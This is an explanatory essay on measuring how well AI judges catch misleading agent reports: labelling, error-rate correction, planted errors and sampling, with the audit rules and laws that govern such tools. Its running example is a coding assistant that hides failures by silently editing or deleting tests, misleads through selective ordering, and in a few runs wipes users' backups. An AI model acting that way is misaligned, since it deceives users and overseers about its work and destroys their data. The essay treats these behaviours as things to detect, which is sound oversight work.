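A rubric can also separate harmless errors from serious ones. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that search transcripts for faults in the test itself, such as an answer key left where the agent could read it. Their scale ran from 0, for no evidence, to 3, for a clear violation that affects whether tasks pass or fail. A scanner that finds every case rated 3 but misses half of those rated 1 may be good enough, but a single accuracy figure would not show this.

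Writing the definition usually requires reading some transcripts first. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give an example from cybersecurity tests in which a model scored surprisingly badly. They read some of the failed attempts and saw that the model was refusing to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals, but further reading showed that models also used different wording to refuse. The guide, which warns that people are often tempted to skip the reading, comes from the UK AI Security Institute and partners including its American counterpart and the makers of Inspect Scout, a program for building scanners.

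### Label the sample before looking at the verdicts

The evaluator next labels a random sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, because people drift towards verdicts they can see, as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators did with GPT-4's suggestions. The sample should exclude transcripts used to write or adjust the judge's instructions, since the judge will look better on those.

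Researchers who validate judges sometimes break this rule. Mohl and colleagues' graders labelled 770 transcripts without the scanners' help during development, but they could see the scanners' output when they labelled the 742 in the final test. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases labels towards that verdict. Showing people the output can still be useful, because Mohl and colleagues' scanners found some faults that their reviewers would have struggled to notice unaided. An evaluator can get independent labels and still catch such faults by having people label blind, then showing them where they and the judge disagree, and keeping both sets of labels. Changes between the two sets show what people missed or where the judge's output misled them.

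People's standards can change as they read, which researchers call *criteria drift*. After 150 transcripts, a grader might read a report in which every sentence is true but which never mentions that the assistant deleted a failing test, and decide that such omissions should count against the assistant. The new rule may well be better, but the first 150 labels follow the old one, and some of the judge's apparent mistakes are cases where it also followed the old rule. NAAIMES accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs and asks them to document each change. The safest course is to settle the rubric on a first batch, freeze it, and then measure the judge on a second batch.

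Some labels remain in dispute. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites two well-known collections of human ratings in which annotators agreed only 66% and 63% of the time. In the paper's own test, people compared pairs of answers in both orders and were inconsistent on about a third of the harder pairs, compared with nearly a quarter for the best AI judges.

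An evaluator can measure disagreement only if at least two people label some of the same cases. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) checked a retail chatbot's judge against 12,980 human-labelled records, far more than most teams could afford, but each record had only one label. If two graders of the coding assistant agree that 12 of 300 reports are misleading and cannot agree on another six, the evaluator can report that between 4% and 6% of the sample is misleading. Dropping the six would leave only the easier cases and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

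### Agreement with people is not enough

The usual measure of a judge's quality is how often it agrees with human graders, but this figure means very little when problems are rare. Suppose 390 of the 10,000 reports are misleading, and the judge catches 312 of them and wrongly flags 288 honest ones. It agrees with a perfect grader on 9,634 reports, or 96.3%. A broken judge that never flagged anything would agree on 9,610, or 96.1%.

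Chehbouni and colleagues make the more basic objection that the human grading used to validate AI judges may itself be poor. Early research on these judges mostly relied on *convergent validity*, which means that a measure correlates with a trusted measure of the same thing, in this case human grading. If tired graders and the judge both take a confident tone as a sign of honesty, they will agree that the most confident-sounding false reports are honest. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that the correlation can look artificially high when the human labels are very uncertain.

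Their framework includes other kinds of validity, and each suggests a test that the evaluator of the coding assistant could run:

- *Content validity* asks whether the measure covers everything relevant. A judge might catch lies about tests and ignore lies about deleted files.
- *Discriminant validity* asks whether the score is picking up something else. Chehbouni and colleagues cite findings that AI judges confuse fluency with relevance, so the evaluator could rewrite some honest reports in clumsy English and see whether the judge starts flagging them.
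- *Predictive validity* asks whether the score predicts something observable. If the judge is any good, code with a flagged report should turn out to be broken more often than code with an unflagged one.

The last test is especially useful because the result of running the code doesn't depend on what graders think of the report. However, the test can miss an assistant's misleading account of code that happens to work.

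Feng and colleagues try to assess judges without human labels by checking whether their preferences are contradictory, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Across 13 models, more consistent judges also tended to do better on tests with human labels, so this is an easy way to weed out bad ones. But consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since one that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

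### From the flagged share to the real share

Say that the labels show that the judge flags 80% of misleading reports, its detection rate, and 3% of honest ones, its false-alarm rate. If *x* is the real share of misleading reports, the flags must add up as follows:

flagged share = detection rate × *x* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *x*)

Rearranging this gives the real share:

*x* = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

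*x* = (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.039, or 3.9%

The numerator subtracts the flags that the judge would produce even if every report were honest. The denominator is the rate at which the judge flags misleading reports minus the rate at which it flags honest ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI judges and derive confidence intervals for the result.

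The corrected share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 5% instead of 3%, the corrected share is (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 1.3%. The numerator shrinks by two-thirds, while the denominator only falls from 0.77 to 0.75.

| Out of 10,000 reports | False-alarm rate 3% | False-alarm rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports | 390 | 133 |
| Misleading reports that the judge flags | 312 | 107 |
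| Honest reports that the judge flags | 288 | 493 |
| Misleading reports that the judge misses | 78 | 27 |

The judge flags 600 reports in both cases, so the number of flags cannot show which column is true. About half the flagged reports are misleading in the first column and fewer than one in five in the second, so reading even 50 flagged transcripts would probably be enough to tell which is true. The correction is most useful when nobody can label the current batch and the evaluator has to use error rates from an earlier one.

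### How the correction goes wrong

Borrowed error rates are only as reliable as the labels used to estimate them, and a small labelled sample leaves wide uncertainty. Suppose the judge had flagged six of 200 reports that the evaluator labelled honest, a false-alarm rate of 3%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The corrected share of misleading reports is nearly 6% at the lower end and below zero at the upper end. With 60 false alarms among 2,000 honest reports, the corrected share would lie between about 2.8% and 4.7%. These calculations treat the 80% detection rate as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

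Both difficulties have occurred in published work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tried the correction on recommendations from a film catalogue, with only three labelled items of one kind. Three of the four corrected figures were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two versions of a system using 48 labelled cases for each. The corrected difference could have been anything from 15 percentage points in one direction to 20 in the other.

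The tool's error rates may also differ between the systems under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark multiple-choice answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, against which the correct answers were known. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' marks with one shared set of error rates, Gemma fell 33 points behind, and the confidence interval did not show that the sign was wrong.

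The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. When a judge is this inaccurate, the denominator of the formula is close to zero, which magnifies any error in the numerator. Dividing by 0.1, for example, multiplies the error by ten. Choosing the correction that gives the most favorable result does not fix this. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the denominator and its uncertainty separately for each system, and weakening the claim when the denominator is small or differs between systems.

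Evaluators often have to assume that a tool's error rates on labelled examples also hold for the cases they use it on, and they should at least say so. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, and the paper used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both comments came from human reviewers, so for those pairs the paper applies the rates on what it calls "a plausible but untested assumption".

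### Combining human and model labels

An evaluator who can label a random sample of the current batch has a better option than using error rates measured on other data. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the AI judge's estimate for the whole batch and adjusts it by the judge's average error on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge flags 6% of all the reports in a batch as misleading. In a random sample of 300, it flags 21 (7%), while people find that 12 (4%) are misleading. The judge overstated the share in the sample by 3 percentage points, so the adjusted estimate for the batch is 6% minus 3 points, or 3%.

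A later version, PPI++, weights the judge's contribution by how informative the judge is. In this example, the best weight is about a half. The judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the batch, so PPI++ lowers the people's estimate of 4% by half a point, to 3.5%. If the judge were useless, its weight would fall to zero and the evaluator would report what people found. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

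Evaluators can sometimes get a more precise estimate by leaving the judge out. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough for correction to help on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but one was on an easier benchmark. By their formula, an evaluator of the coding assistant with 300 random labels would also estimate the overall share more precisely by ignoring the judge than by using the labels to correct the judge. PPI++ would do better than either, giving an estimate about as precise as 480 labels would give alone. The judge is still needed to find the individual reports, because an estimate of the overall share doesn't identify them.

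Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same population as the batch. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works if problems are more or less common in the batch than in the labelled set, as long as the judge's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues prefer it for that reason.

Newer methods mostly try to get more from fewer labels, though all the methods here still need people to label some cases correctly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the old correction with PPI++ and a related estimator, which are both more precise when the verdict is a simple yes or no. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) fits a statistical model under limits on how bad the judge can be. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets evaluators choose which models people compare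 next based on earlier answers, whereas most methods require those choices to be fixed in advance. In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose a regression model that checks for a judge's biases while answering the evaluator's main question.

### Reading what the judge did not flag

The judge's misses are among the 9,400 reports it passed, so someone has to read a random selection of those. Suppose the evaluator reads 300 and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the unflagged reports were misleading, the chance of picking 300 honest ones in a row would be

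(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged reports, or 94 of 9,400, are misleading. Dividing 3 by the number of cases read gives roughly the same limit. Even if the tool had missed 78 misleading reports, as in the first column of the table, the evaluator would still have about an 8% chance of drawing 300 honest reports.

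Lowering the bound to ten misses would require reading roughly 2,500 unflagged transcripts, more than a quarter of them, even if readers spot every problem. If they spot only 80%, the bound after 300 clean transcripts rises from 94 misses to about 118. Mohl and colleagues account for missed problems when they calculate how many transcripts are needed to rule out a fault in 5% of runs. If no faults are found, a person who notices 80% of them has to read about 75 transcripts, and a scanner that detects only half has to process about 120.

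The evaluator also needs to weight the unflagged sample correctly. Suppose the evaluator labels 200 flagged reports and 200 unflagged ones, and finds that 104 of the flagged reports and two of the unflagged ones are misleading. From the raw counts, the judge appears to have caught 104 of 106, or 98%. But each flagged report in the sample represents three in the batch, and each unflagged one represents 47. The weighted estimate is 312 caught and 94 missed, a detection rate of 77%. This estimate is rough, because a single extra miss in the sample would lower it to 69%.

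In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), people checked 318 records that an AI had labeled, made up of a random sample and every record on which the AI had reported low confidence. The study used only the random sample to estimate the errors in the 849 unchecked records, which kept the low-confidence records from skewing the estimate. In the random sample, about 96% of the AI's labels were right, but it had found only 84% of the labels that should have been present.

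### Planting errors

A random sample of 300 transcripts would contain about 12 misleading reports, too few to measure the judge's detection rate well. If the judge catches 10 of the 12, its detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. The evaluator can create more cases, for example by editing 50 honest reports so that they hide a failure. If the judge catches 40 of those, the range is 67% to 89%.

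Airports test their screeners this way, with software that projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The test also keeps screeners expecting threats, which matters because people miss more of what they seldom see. The results are weaker evidence of whether screeners would catch a bomb that looks like nothing in the picture library. Findings about human screeners don't apply directly to an AI judge, which doesn't get bored, but they are relevant to the people who read the judge's flags.

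*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND, an American research organisation, that tests AI judges by making controlled changes to the material they grade. Some changes should alter the verdict, such as rewriting a good answer so that it breaks the rubric, while others should not, such as adding blank lines, rephrasing a sentence or padding the answer. The tool also submits identical material several times. For transcripts of AI agents, one language model plans edits that introduce or remove a violation, another makes them, and a person can accept, correct or reject the result.

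Dev and colleagues tried it on four judges and four sets of material, and no judge was reliable throughout. Changes in layout generally reduced reliability more than changes in wording. The judges did worst on school essays marked from 1 to 6, where their average rate of giving the exact mark expected ranged from 37% to 53%, though they were often only a mark or so out. On transcripts with planted violations, three judges each caught 14 of 16 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Three judges each wrongly flagged one of the 16 corrected transcripts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged four. The cheapest judge, Llama 4 Maverick, matched or beat the others in much of the testing.

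The samples are too small to rank the judges. A score of 14 out of 16 is compatible with a true detection rate between about 64% and 97%, and 11 out of 16 with one between 44% and 86%. The results are better evidence that judges have particular weaknesses, which an evaluator can look for before choosing one. Good planted errors also take a lot of work. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts in which the software tried to introduce a violation, partly because the model making the edits resisted writing harmful material.

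Planted errors that are easy to catch make a judge look better than it is. If every edited report contradicts the test log in the next line, a judge may catch 90% of them but far fewer natural errors, where the assistant's account is only slightly too rosy. Someone other than the person who wrote the judge's instructions should write the errors, and some should copy known real cases. The evaluator should also plant them before anyone collects the transcripts for analysis. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed one because its transcript was never included in the search, and testing the search tool alone would not have revealed that. The same planted errors can also be used to measure how many people catch without the judge's help.

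### Problems too rare to sample

Suppose the evaluator is worried about something much rarer, such as the assistant wiping a user's backups, which happened in five of the 10,000 transcripts. A random sample of 300 has about a 14% chance of including even one. The correction formula also fails, because a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 300 transcripts, and a small error in estimating that rate would shift the count by more than the four or five real cases.

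For problems like this, finding each case matters more than knowing the total. Someone has to read every flagged transcript, so false alarms add to the workload. The evaluator can also read the unflagged transcripts that seem most likely to contain problems. In their guide to log analysis, Dubois and colleagues suggest runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, runs that met tool errors or reached their text limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also advise sampling more heavily from rare but important categories, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. Choosing transcripts this way makes discoveries more likely, but it can't show how common a problem is unless the evaluator knows the chance of choosing each transcript.

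Planted errors may then be the only way to estimate a detection rate. Mohl and colleagues had too few natural violations to develop their scanners, so they created some by altering tasks and instructions. They left these out of the final test, so it shows how the scanners did on real faults, but detection of the rarest ones is hard to measure. The scanners did find confirmed faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that random reading would probably have missed. An imperfect tool can therefore be worth using to find problems even when a clean result is only weak evidence that there are none.

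### When the tool or the system changes

A measured error rate applies only to the judge and instructions that were tested. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full records of what the judge received and wrote, along with the model version, supplier, instructions, settings and test code version. It warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero, and that the same model may have different abilities depending on the supplier. The retail chatbot team's system stores about 50,000 records a day, each with the verdict, the judge's name, the version of its instructions and the time, so when something looks wrong, staff can at least find out which verdicts came from which judge.

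Suppose the supplier updates the judge that checks the coding assistant, and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 3% to 5%. In the next batch, the judge again flags 6% of reports. An evaluator who uses the old rates will estimate that 3.9% of the reports are misleading, when the true figure is 1.3%, and will conclude that nothing has changed.

Testing a new judge takes little work, because it can mark transcripts that people have already labelled. A new coding assistant takes more work, because people have to label some of its own transcripts. Its misleading reports may be harder to spot than its predecessor's, as Gemma's wrong answers were for Fiedler's judges. If a team keeps adjusting the judge's instructions until its score on a labelled set improves, that set is no longer a fair test and the team needs a new one.

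### A check that fails for different reasons

In the example, all this work still leaves 78 misleading reports undetected. A second AI judge may miss most of the same ones, for the reasons given in the earlier calculation of shared errors. Dev and colleagues found that their best group of three judges did no better on agent transcripts than the best single judge.

A cruder tool might help more. Suppose that in 50 of the 78 reports, the assistant had edited a test file without saying so. A deterministic program that compares the test files before and after each run would find all 50. It would also flag legitimate edits and miss the other 28, but its errors would not depend on the report's wording, as the judge's do. Other checks of this kind include running the assistant's code on new inputs and asking the user a week later whether the code worked.

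NAAIMES suggests supplementing people's reading with both pattern searches and AI scanners, and weighing a rule-based grader against an AI judge before choosing one. It also warns that automating can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. A machine can compare files more easily than it can judge candour, so a team could end up measuring edited files and reporting the result as a measure of honesty.

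### Failures that nobody has seen before

The strongest objection to relying on measured error rates is that every step so far uses errors somebody can already recognise. People write the rubric from problems they know about, plant errors they have thought of and label transcripts by standards they already have. If next month's assistant misleads its users in a new way, the judge's 80% detection rate doesn't show whether the judge would catch it. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it can't include a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

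Part of the justification is continued random sampling, which can turn up failures nobody anticipated. Advance testing can only cover known failures. If a new kind of deception appears in 1% of the transcripts that the judge passed, a random sample of 300 of them will include at least one example about 95% of the time. This is a strong reason to keep reading random transcripts from each new batch after a judge has passed its tests.

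Sampling works only if the new failure is common enough to appear in the sample and the reader recognises it. A reader who thinks of dishonesty as false statements may overlook an assistant that tells the truth in an order designed to make users stop reading. Checks on outcomes, such as whether the code runs, can reveal that something is wrong even if no one recognises how the report was misleading. Neither sampling nor outcome checks offer much protection against a very rare failure that causes all its harm the first time it occurs.

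Human experts have the same limitation, and even a fully readable program could meet a case its writers never considered. But nobody can work out an AI judge's limits by reading it, as an engineer could have done with the Ariane software, so the evaluator has to limit the conclusion. After reading 300 unflagged transcripts and finding nothing, the evaluator can report that at most about 1% of the unflagged reports in this batch are misleading in ways that the readers would recognise. This finding does not cover next month's assistant, and it is much narrower than a claim that the current one is honest.

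## What do audit rules and laws ask of people who rely on these tools?

Evaluators who limit their conclusions this carefully mostly do so by choice. Financial auditors have less choice because they sign an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to a reader, and regulators later inspect some of their files. Audit regulators have therefore had to decide what an auditor should do before relying on a tool that nobody can interpret.

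### How audit firms approve a tool

In 2024 the FRC asked the UK's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they *certify* tools, which means checking that a tool is reliable and suitable for audits. A central team usually ran the process, with approval from the tool's owner and from specialists in audit methods. Firms often tried a tool on a few audits before releasing it more widely.

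All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with what they expected or by reading its code. Reading the code reveals little about a learned tool, so the comparison matters more for such tools. The firms were less consistent in their other precautions.

| Practice | Firms, out of six |
|---|---|
| Tested tools before releasing them | 6 |
| Recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form | 2 |
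| Made tool owners confirm every year whether anything significant had changed | 2 |
| Recertified every tool at least once every three years | 1 |
| Formally measured how tools affected the quality of audits | 0 |

Most firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on the tool's owner to notice the change. That can work for software a firm maintains itself, since the owner usually helps approve each change, but it is riskier for a model that an outside supplier can update without telling the firm.

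Firms mainly monitored how many audit teams were using a tool, usually for licensing. A firm might know that 300 teams had run its journal detector without knowing whether they had found more fraud. Adeel Ahmed, an audit manager, argued in July 2026 that senior managers should check whether AI is improving audits, not just whether people are using it more.

The FRC's findings, published in June 2025, are based on what firms reported in the second quarter of 2024. Firms were then using generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, for things like chatbots but not for audit procedures. They acknowledged that their certification might not cover the risks of AI and were planning changes.

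Some audit firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, published in July, though inspectors saw little of it in the past year's audits. Christopher Alkan, a business journalist, reported in August 2026 that EY had handed part of its work on journal entries to AI agents. EY says it tests and certifies such tools before release, then monitors them for *model drift*, a gradual change in a model's behaviour. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants that also inspects audits, mentions firms whose in-house IT teams vet new or updated applications in its *Audit monitoring insights 2026*.

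These are encouraging signs, but they don't show that the six firms have closed the gaps listed in the table. The FRC plans a new review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI.

### What the FRC expects

Alongside its 2025 review, the FRC issued guidance on documenting AI tools. The regulator expects a firm to keep central records of what a tool does, when teams should use it, why the firm is confident it works, and how it is "appropriately explainable". The file for each audit may then need only a short description, the version number, any settings or prompts the team chose, and how the team used the output. If a supplier updates a tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures the tool remains suitable.

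If a firm records which version of a tool each audit used, it can find the audits affected by a fault discovered later. For example, a firm might learn in September that the June version of its detector missed journals posted on Sundays. Without version records, it may have to reopen every audit that used the detector.

The FRC also warns that too much documentation takes time from work that would improve the audit more. A team that checks everything a research tool produces against the cited sources may need to document less about the tool. But regulators can investigate only what firms have kept. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's summary, *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026*, the FRC wants firms' data retention policies to cover their use of AI. Firms have given it incomplete information in investigations, partly because they applied search logic incorrectly.

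In March 2026 the FRC followed up with guidance on generative AI and AI agents. It describes four ways for a firm to gain confidence in a tool's output: designing the system well, certifying it, training and governing the staff who use it, and having people review its work. A firm can do more of some and less of others. It may use a component whose internal logic it can't inspect, but may need to test that component more. The FRC recommends testing varied cases because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will do badly.

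The FRC sets no maximum error rate, and two of its hypothetical examples show why a single limit would be hard to set. In the first, a language model summarises a company's board minutes. The auditor must also read the minutes, so the firm can tolerate some omissions in the summary. In the second, a language model looks for risky terms in contracts, another component turns its findings into scores, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract, so the firm depends much more on how well the tool did in testing.

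A weakness of the contract example is that it includes no random sample of the contracts that the tool passed over, which is where its misses would be. Auditors are supposed to watch for signs that the unselected contracts are riskier than expected, but they do so while testing the selected ones. The tool can refer doubtful cases to a person, but only if it classifies them as doubtful.

Some of the FRC's suggested safeguards also look weak in light of the research. It suggests that a tool could show its chain of thought to help auditors interpret its output, but a chain of thought may not describe what produced the answer. It also suggests having one language model review another's output, but the two models can make the same errors. It wants reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but experiments have found that awareness alone does little to reduce it. Research better supports its advice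 that reviewers form an independent view of some or all of the output, particularly if they do so before seeing the tool's answer.

### Who is accountable for the tool's mistake?

In the UK, the firm and the *Responsible Individual*, the person authorised to sign the audit report, remain accountable. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable". Neither the firm nor the individual can transfer this responsibility to a software supplier.

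An auditor can be accountable for an opinion without being at fault every time a tool misses something, because an audit provides reasonable assurance, not certainty. If a certified detector missed a fraudulent journal entry, an inspector would ask whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence for the opinion, used the detector for its intended purpose and followed up any warning signs. An auditor who had done all this could have a good defence even though the accounts were wrong.

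The FRC's rule makes the person who signs the audit opinion answerable for it. This gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they may not be able to judge the tool. They usually depend on the central team that certified it, and that team may depend on a supplier that keeps its training data private. The rule doesn't settle whether the signer could have known that the tool was unreliable.

AI tools can also compromise an auditor's independence. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, reports on the FRC's November advice for auditors who share their technology's findings with the companies they audit, or give those companies access to the technology. The FRC considers the risk greater when the work behind a finding isn't part of the audit. For instance, if an auditor's tool recommends a new way of approving payments and the company adopts it, the auditor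 may have to judge its own advice the following year.

### International and American standards

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes standards that many countries adopt, sometimes with changes. Its quality management standard, ISQM 1, requires firms to obtain or develop, implement, maintain and use technology appropriately. The UK has its own version, which underlies the FRC's work on certification. Another of the board's standards, ISA 220 (Revised), lists automation bias among the tendencies that can impair an auditor's judgement.

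The American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has focused more on evidence. It amended two standards to cover *technology-assisted analysis*, in which auditors use software to analyse electronic information. The amendments are meant to make auditors who use such analysis less likely to sign a report without enough appropriate evidence. They emphasise controls over information technology and the need for sufficiently detailed data (Federal Register, 2024). They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

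One new paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed to its auditor, such as bank records. The PCAOB (2025) says auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company processed it, and carry out tests. This is sensible because even a perfect detector will miss a fraud if someone has removed the relevant entries, though good data doesn't make a detector accurate.

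The American counterpart to ISQM 1 is QC 1000, a standard on how audit firms control quality. *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) gives its effective date as 15 December 2026. In September the PCAOB voted to ease the standard's requirements (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

The international standard regulates how a firm manages its tools, while the American amendments mainly regulate the evidence that goes into an analysis and the conclusions auditors may draw from that analysis. Neither sets a minimum detection rate. Other regulators are adding guidance. Alkan reports that the Dutch markets regulator published 12 "building blocks" for controlling audit tools in December 2025 and made AI tools in audits a priority for 2026.

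### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than audit standards by making human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers, broadly the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

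Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date applies unless the delay became law before then.

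Neither article requires anyone to measure how many of the system's mistakes the overseers catch. An organisation could train its staff about automation bias, give them authority to overrule the system and still not know whether they ever do so correctly. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately.

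These duties don't apply to most testing tools, because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and assessing students, but not financial audit or the testing of AI models. An AI judge could therefore be high-risk when it marks school essays but not when it marks a chatbot's answers about nerve agents. The Act also exempts some tools that check people's finished work, such as one that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's past marking, as long as they don't profile individuals or replace human assessment without proper review.

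### Rules for AI evaluators' own tools

EU law applies to evaluators' tools mainly through its rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 55, companies that make the most capable of these models must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

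Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to scientifically rigorous, reproducible evaluations and to giving qualified evaluators enough time and access. When an AI judge grades a test for dangerous abilities, its accuracy matters to that rigour, since a badly graded test doesn't measure what it is supposed to. But the code doesn't set a maximum error rate for judges or prescribe a way to validate them.

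These commitments also bind the company that makes the model. An outside evaluator has no equivalent duty under the code unless its contract with the company imposes one. The Act has a broader requirement, which took effect in February 2025, that organisations make sure their staff know enough about AI. This covers evaluation teams that use AI professionally. The Commission has proposed replacing it with a duty on governments to encourage such knowledge.

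### Machine evidence in American courts

Evidence law applies when someone uses a tool's output to prove a point in court. Draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would subject that output to the reliability test that a human expert's testimony must already meet. The output would have to help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

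The advisory committee is still studying the draft, so it isn't law. Meanwhile, federal courts can use existing rules, which let a party authenticate a result by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process is accurate. The draft would put the burden on the party relying on the machine, unlike the presumption that protected Horizon in Britain.

Either test would be hard to meet with a learned tool that changes often. The party would need to show that the version used in the case was reliable. The supplier might have withdrawn that version years before the trial, and results from testing a later version would be weak evidence about the earlier one.

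### Certify the tool, qualify the person or hold someone liable

Certification can establish a tool's error rate on known cases, but only for the version tested. Suppose a supplier replaces a model every 12 weeks and withdraws the old one immediately, and an audit firm needs three weeks to certify each version. For a quarter of the year, the firm must either go without a certified tool or use one it has not tested. The supplier could solve this by keeping the old version available for three more weeks. The firm could also shorten certification by keeping a set of labelled cases ready.

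Requirements for competent people are less affected when the model changes, because an auditor who can recognise a fraudulent journal entry doesn't suddenly lose that ability. But the auditor's knowledge of where the tool goes wrong may become out of date, and nobody has a reason to update it if the supplier didn't announce the change. The FRC's guidance and the AI Act cover training and competence in more detail than proof that people can still find errors unaided. Neither has an equivalent of the rules that require pilots and reactor operators to have practised recently.

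Under liability rules, someone can remain responsible for the outcome however the supplier changes the tool. Liability also gives organisations a reason to keep their own safeguards when much of the harm from a mistake would fall on others. But people can sue only over mistakes they discover, and the problems a tool misses may stay hidden for years.

Liability may also fall on someone who couldn't have prevented the error. A new EU product liability directive addresses part of this problem by treating software as a product and making its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects introduced by updates the manufacturer controls. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not the money an investor loses when an audit misses a fraud.

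For a tool that changes often, certification seems the best starting point because it is the only one of these approaches that tests the new version directly. It works only if each change triggers a new test, and the firms in the FRC's review relied on someone to notice the change.

### The case against heavier rules

A rule that sets a high minimum detection rate could ban a tool that makes audits better. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 contracts contain accounting errors, and an auditor has time to examine 60. A random selection would include an average of 0.6 faulty contracts (20 × 60 ÷ 2,000). A tool that selects 60 contracts and includes 12 of the faulty ones would catch 20 times as many, but a rule requiring a 90% detection rate would prohibit it because it catches only 60% of them.

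The FRC accepts this reasoning and allows firms to tolerate more errors from a tool if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion is still lower than with the alternatives. The example exaggerates the benefit, since auditors often already choose which contracts to check based on risk. Auditors can also use a random sample, but not the tool's selection, to estimate how many errors remain in the other contracts.

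Detailed rules can be hard to follow, too. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, asked the PCAOB to defer paragraph .10A, arguing in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) that the paragraph wasn't clear enough to implement successfully without further guidance. That September, the PCAOB issued a policy statement on implementing the paragraph. Audit firms have an interest in lighter rules, but they can reasonably object to a requirement they can't interpret.

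Smaller firms would find heavy rules hardest to follow because they are more likely to buy tools from suppliers and have fewer specialists to test them. Even the FRC's non-binding guidance takes time to digest, according to ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). If retesting is expensive, firms may delay updates that would make their tools more accurate.

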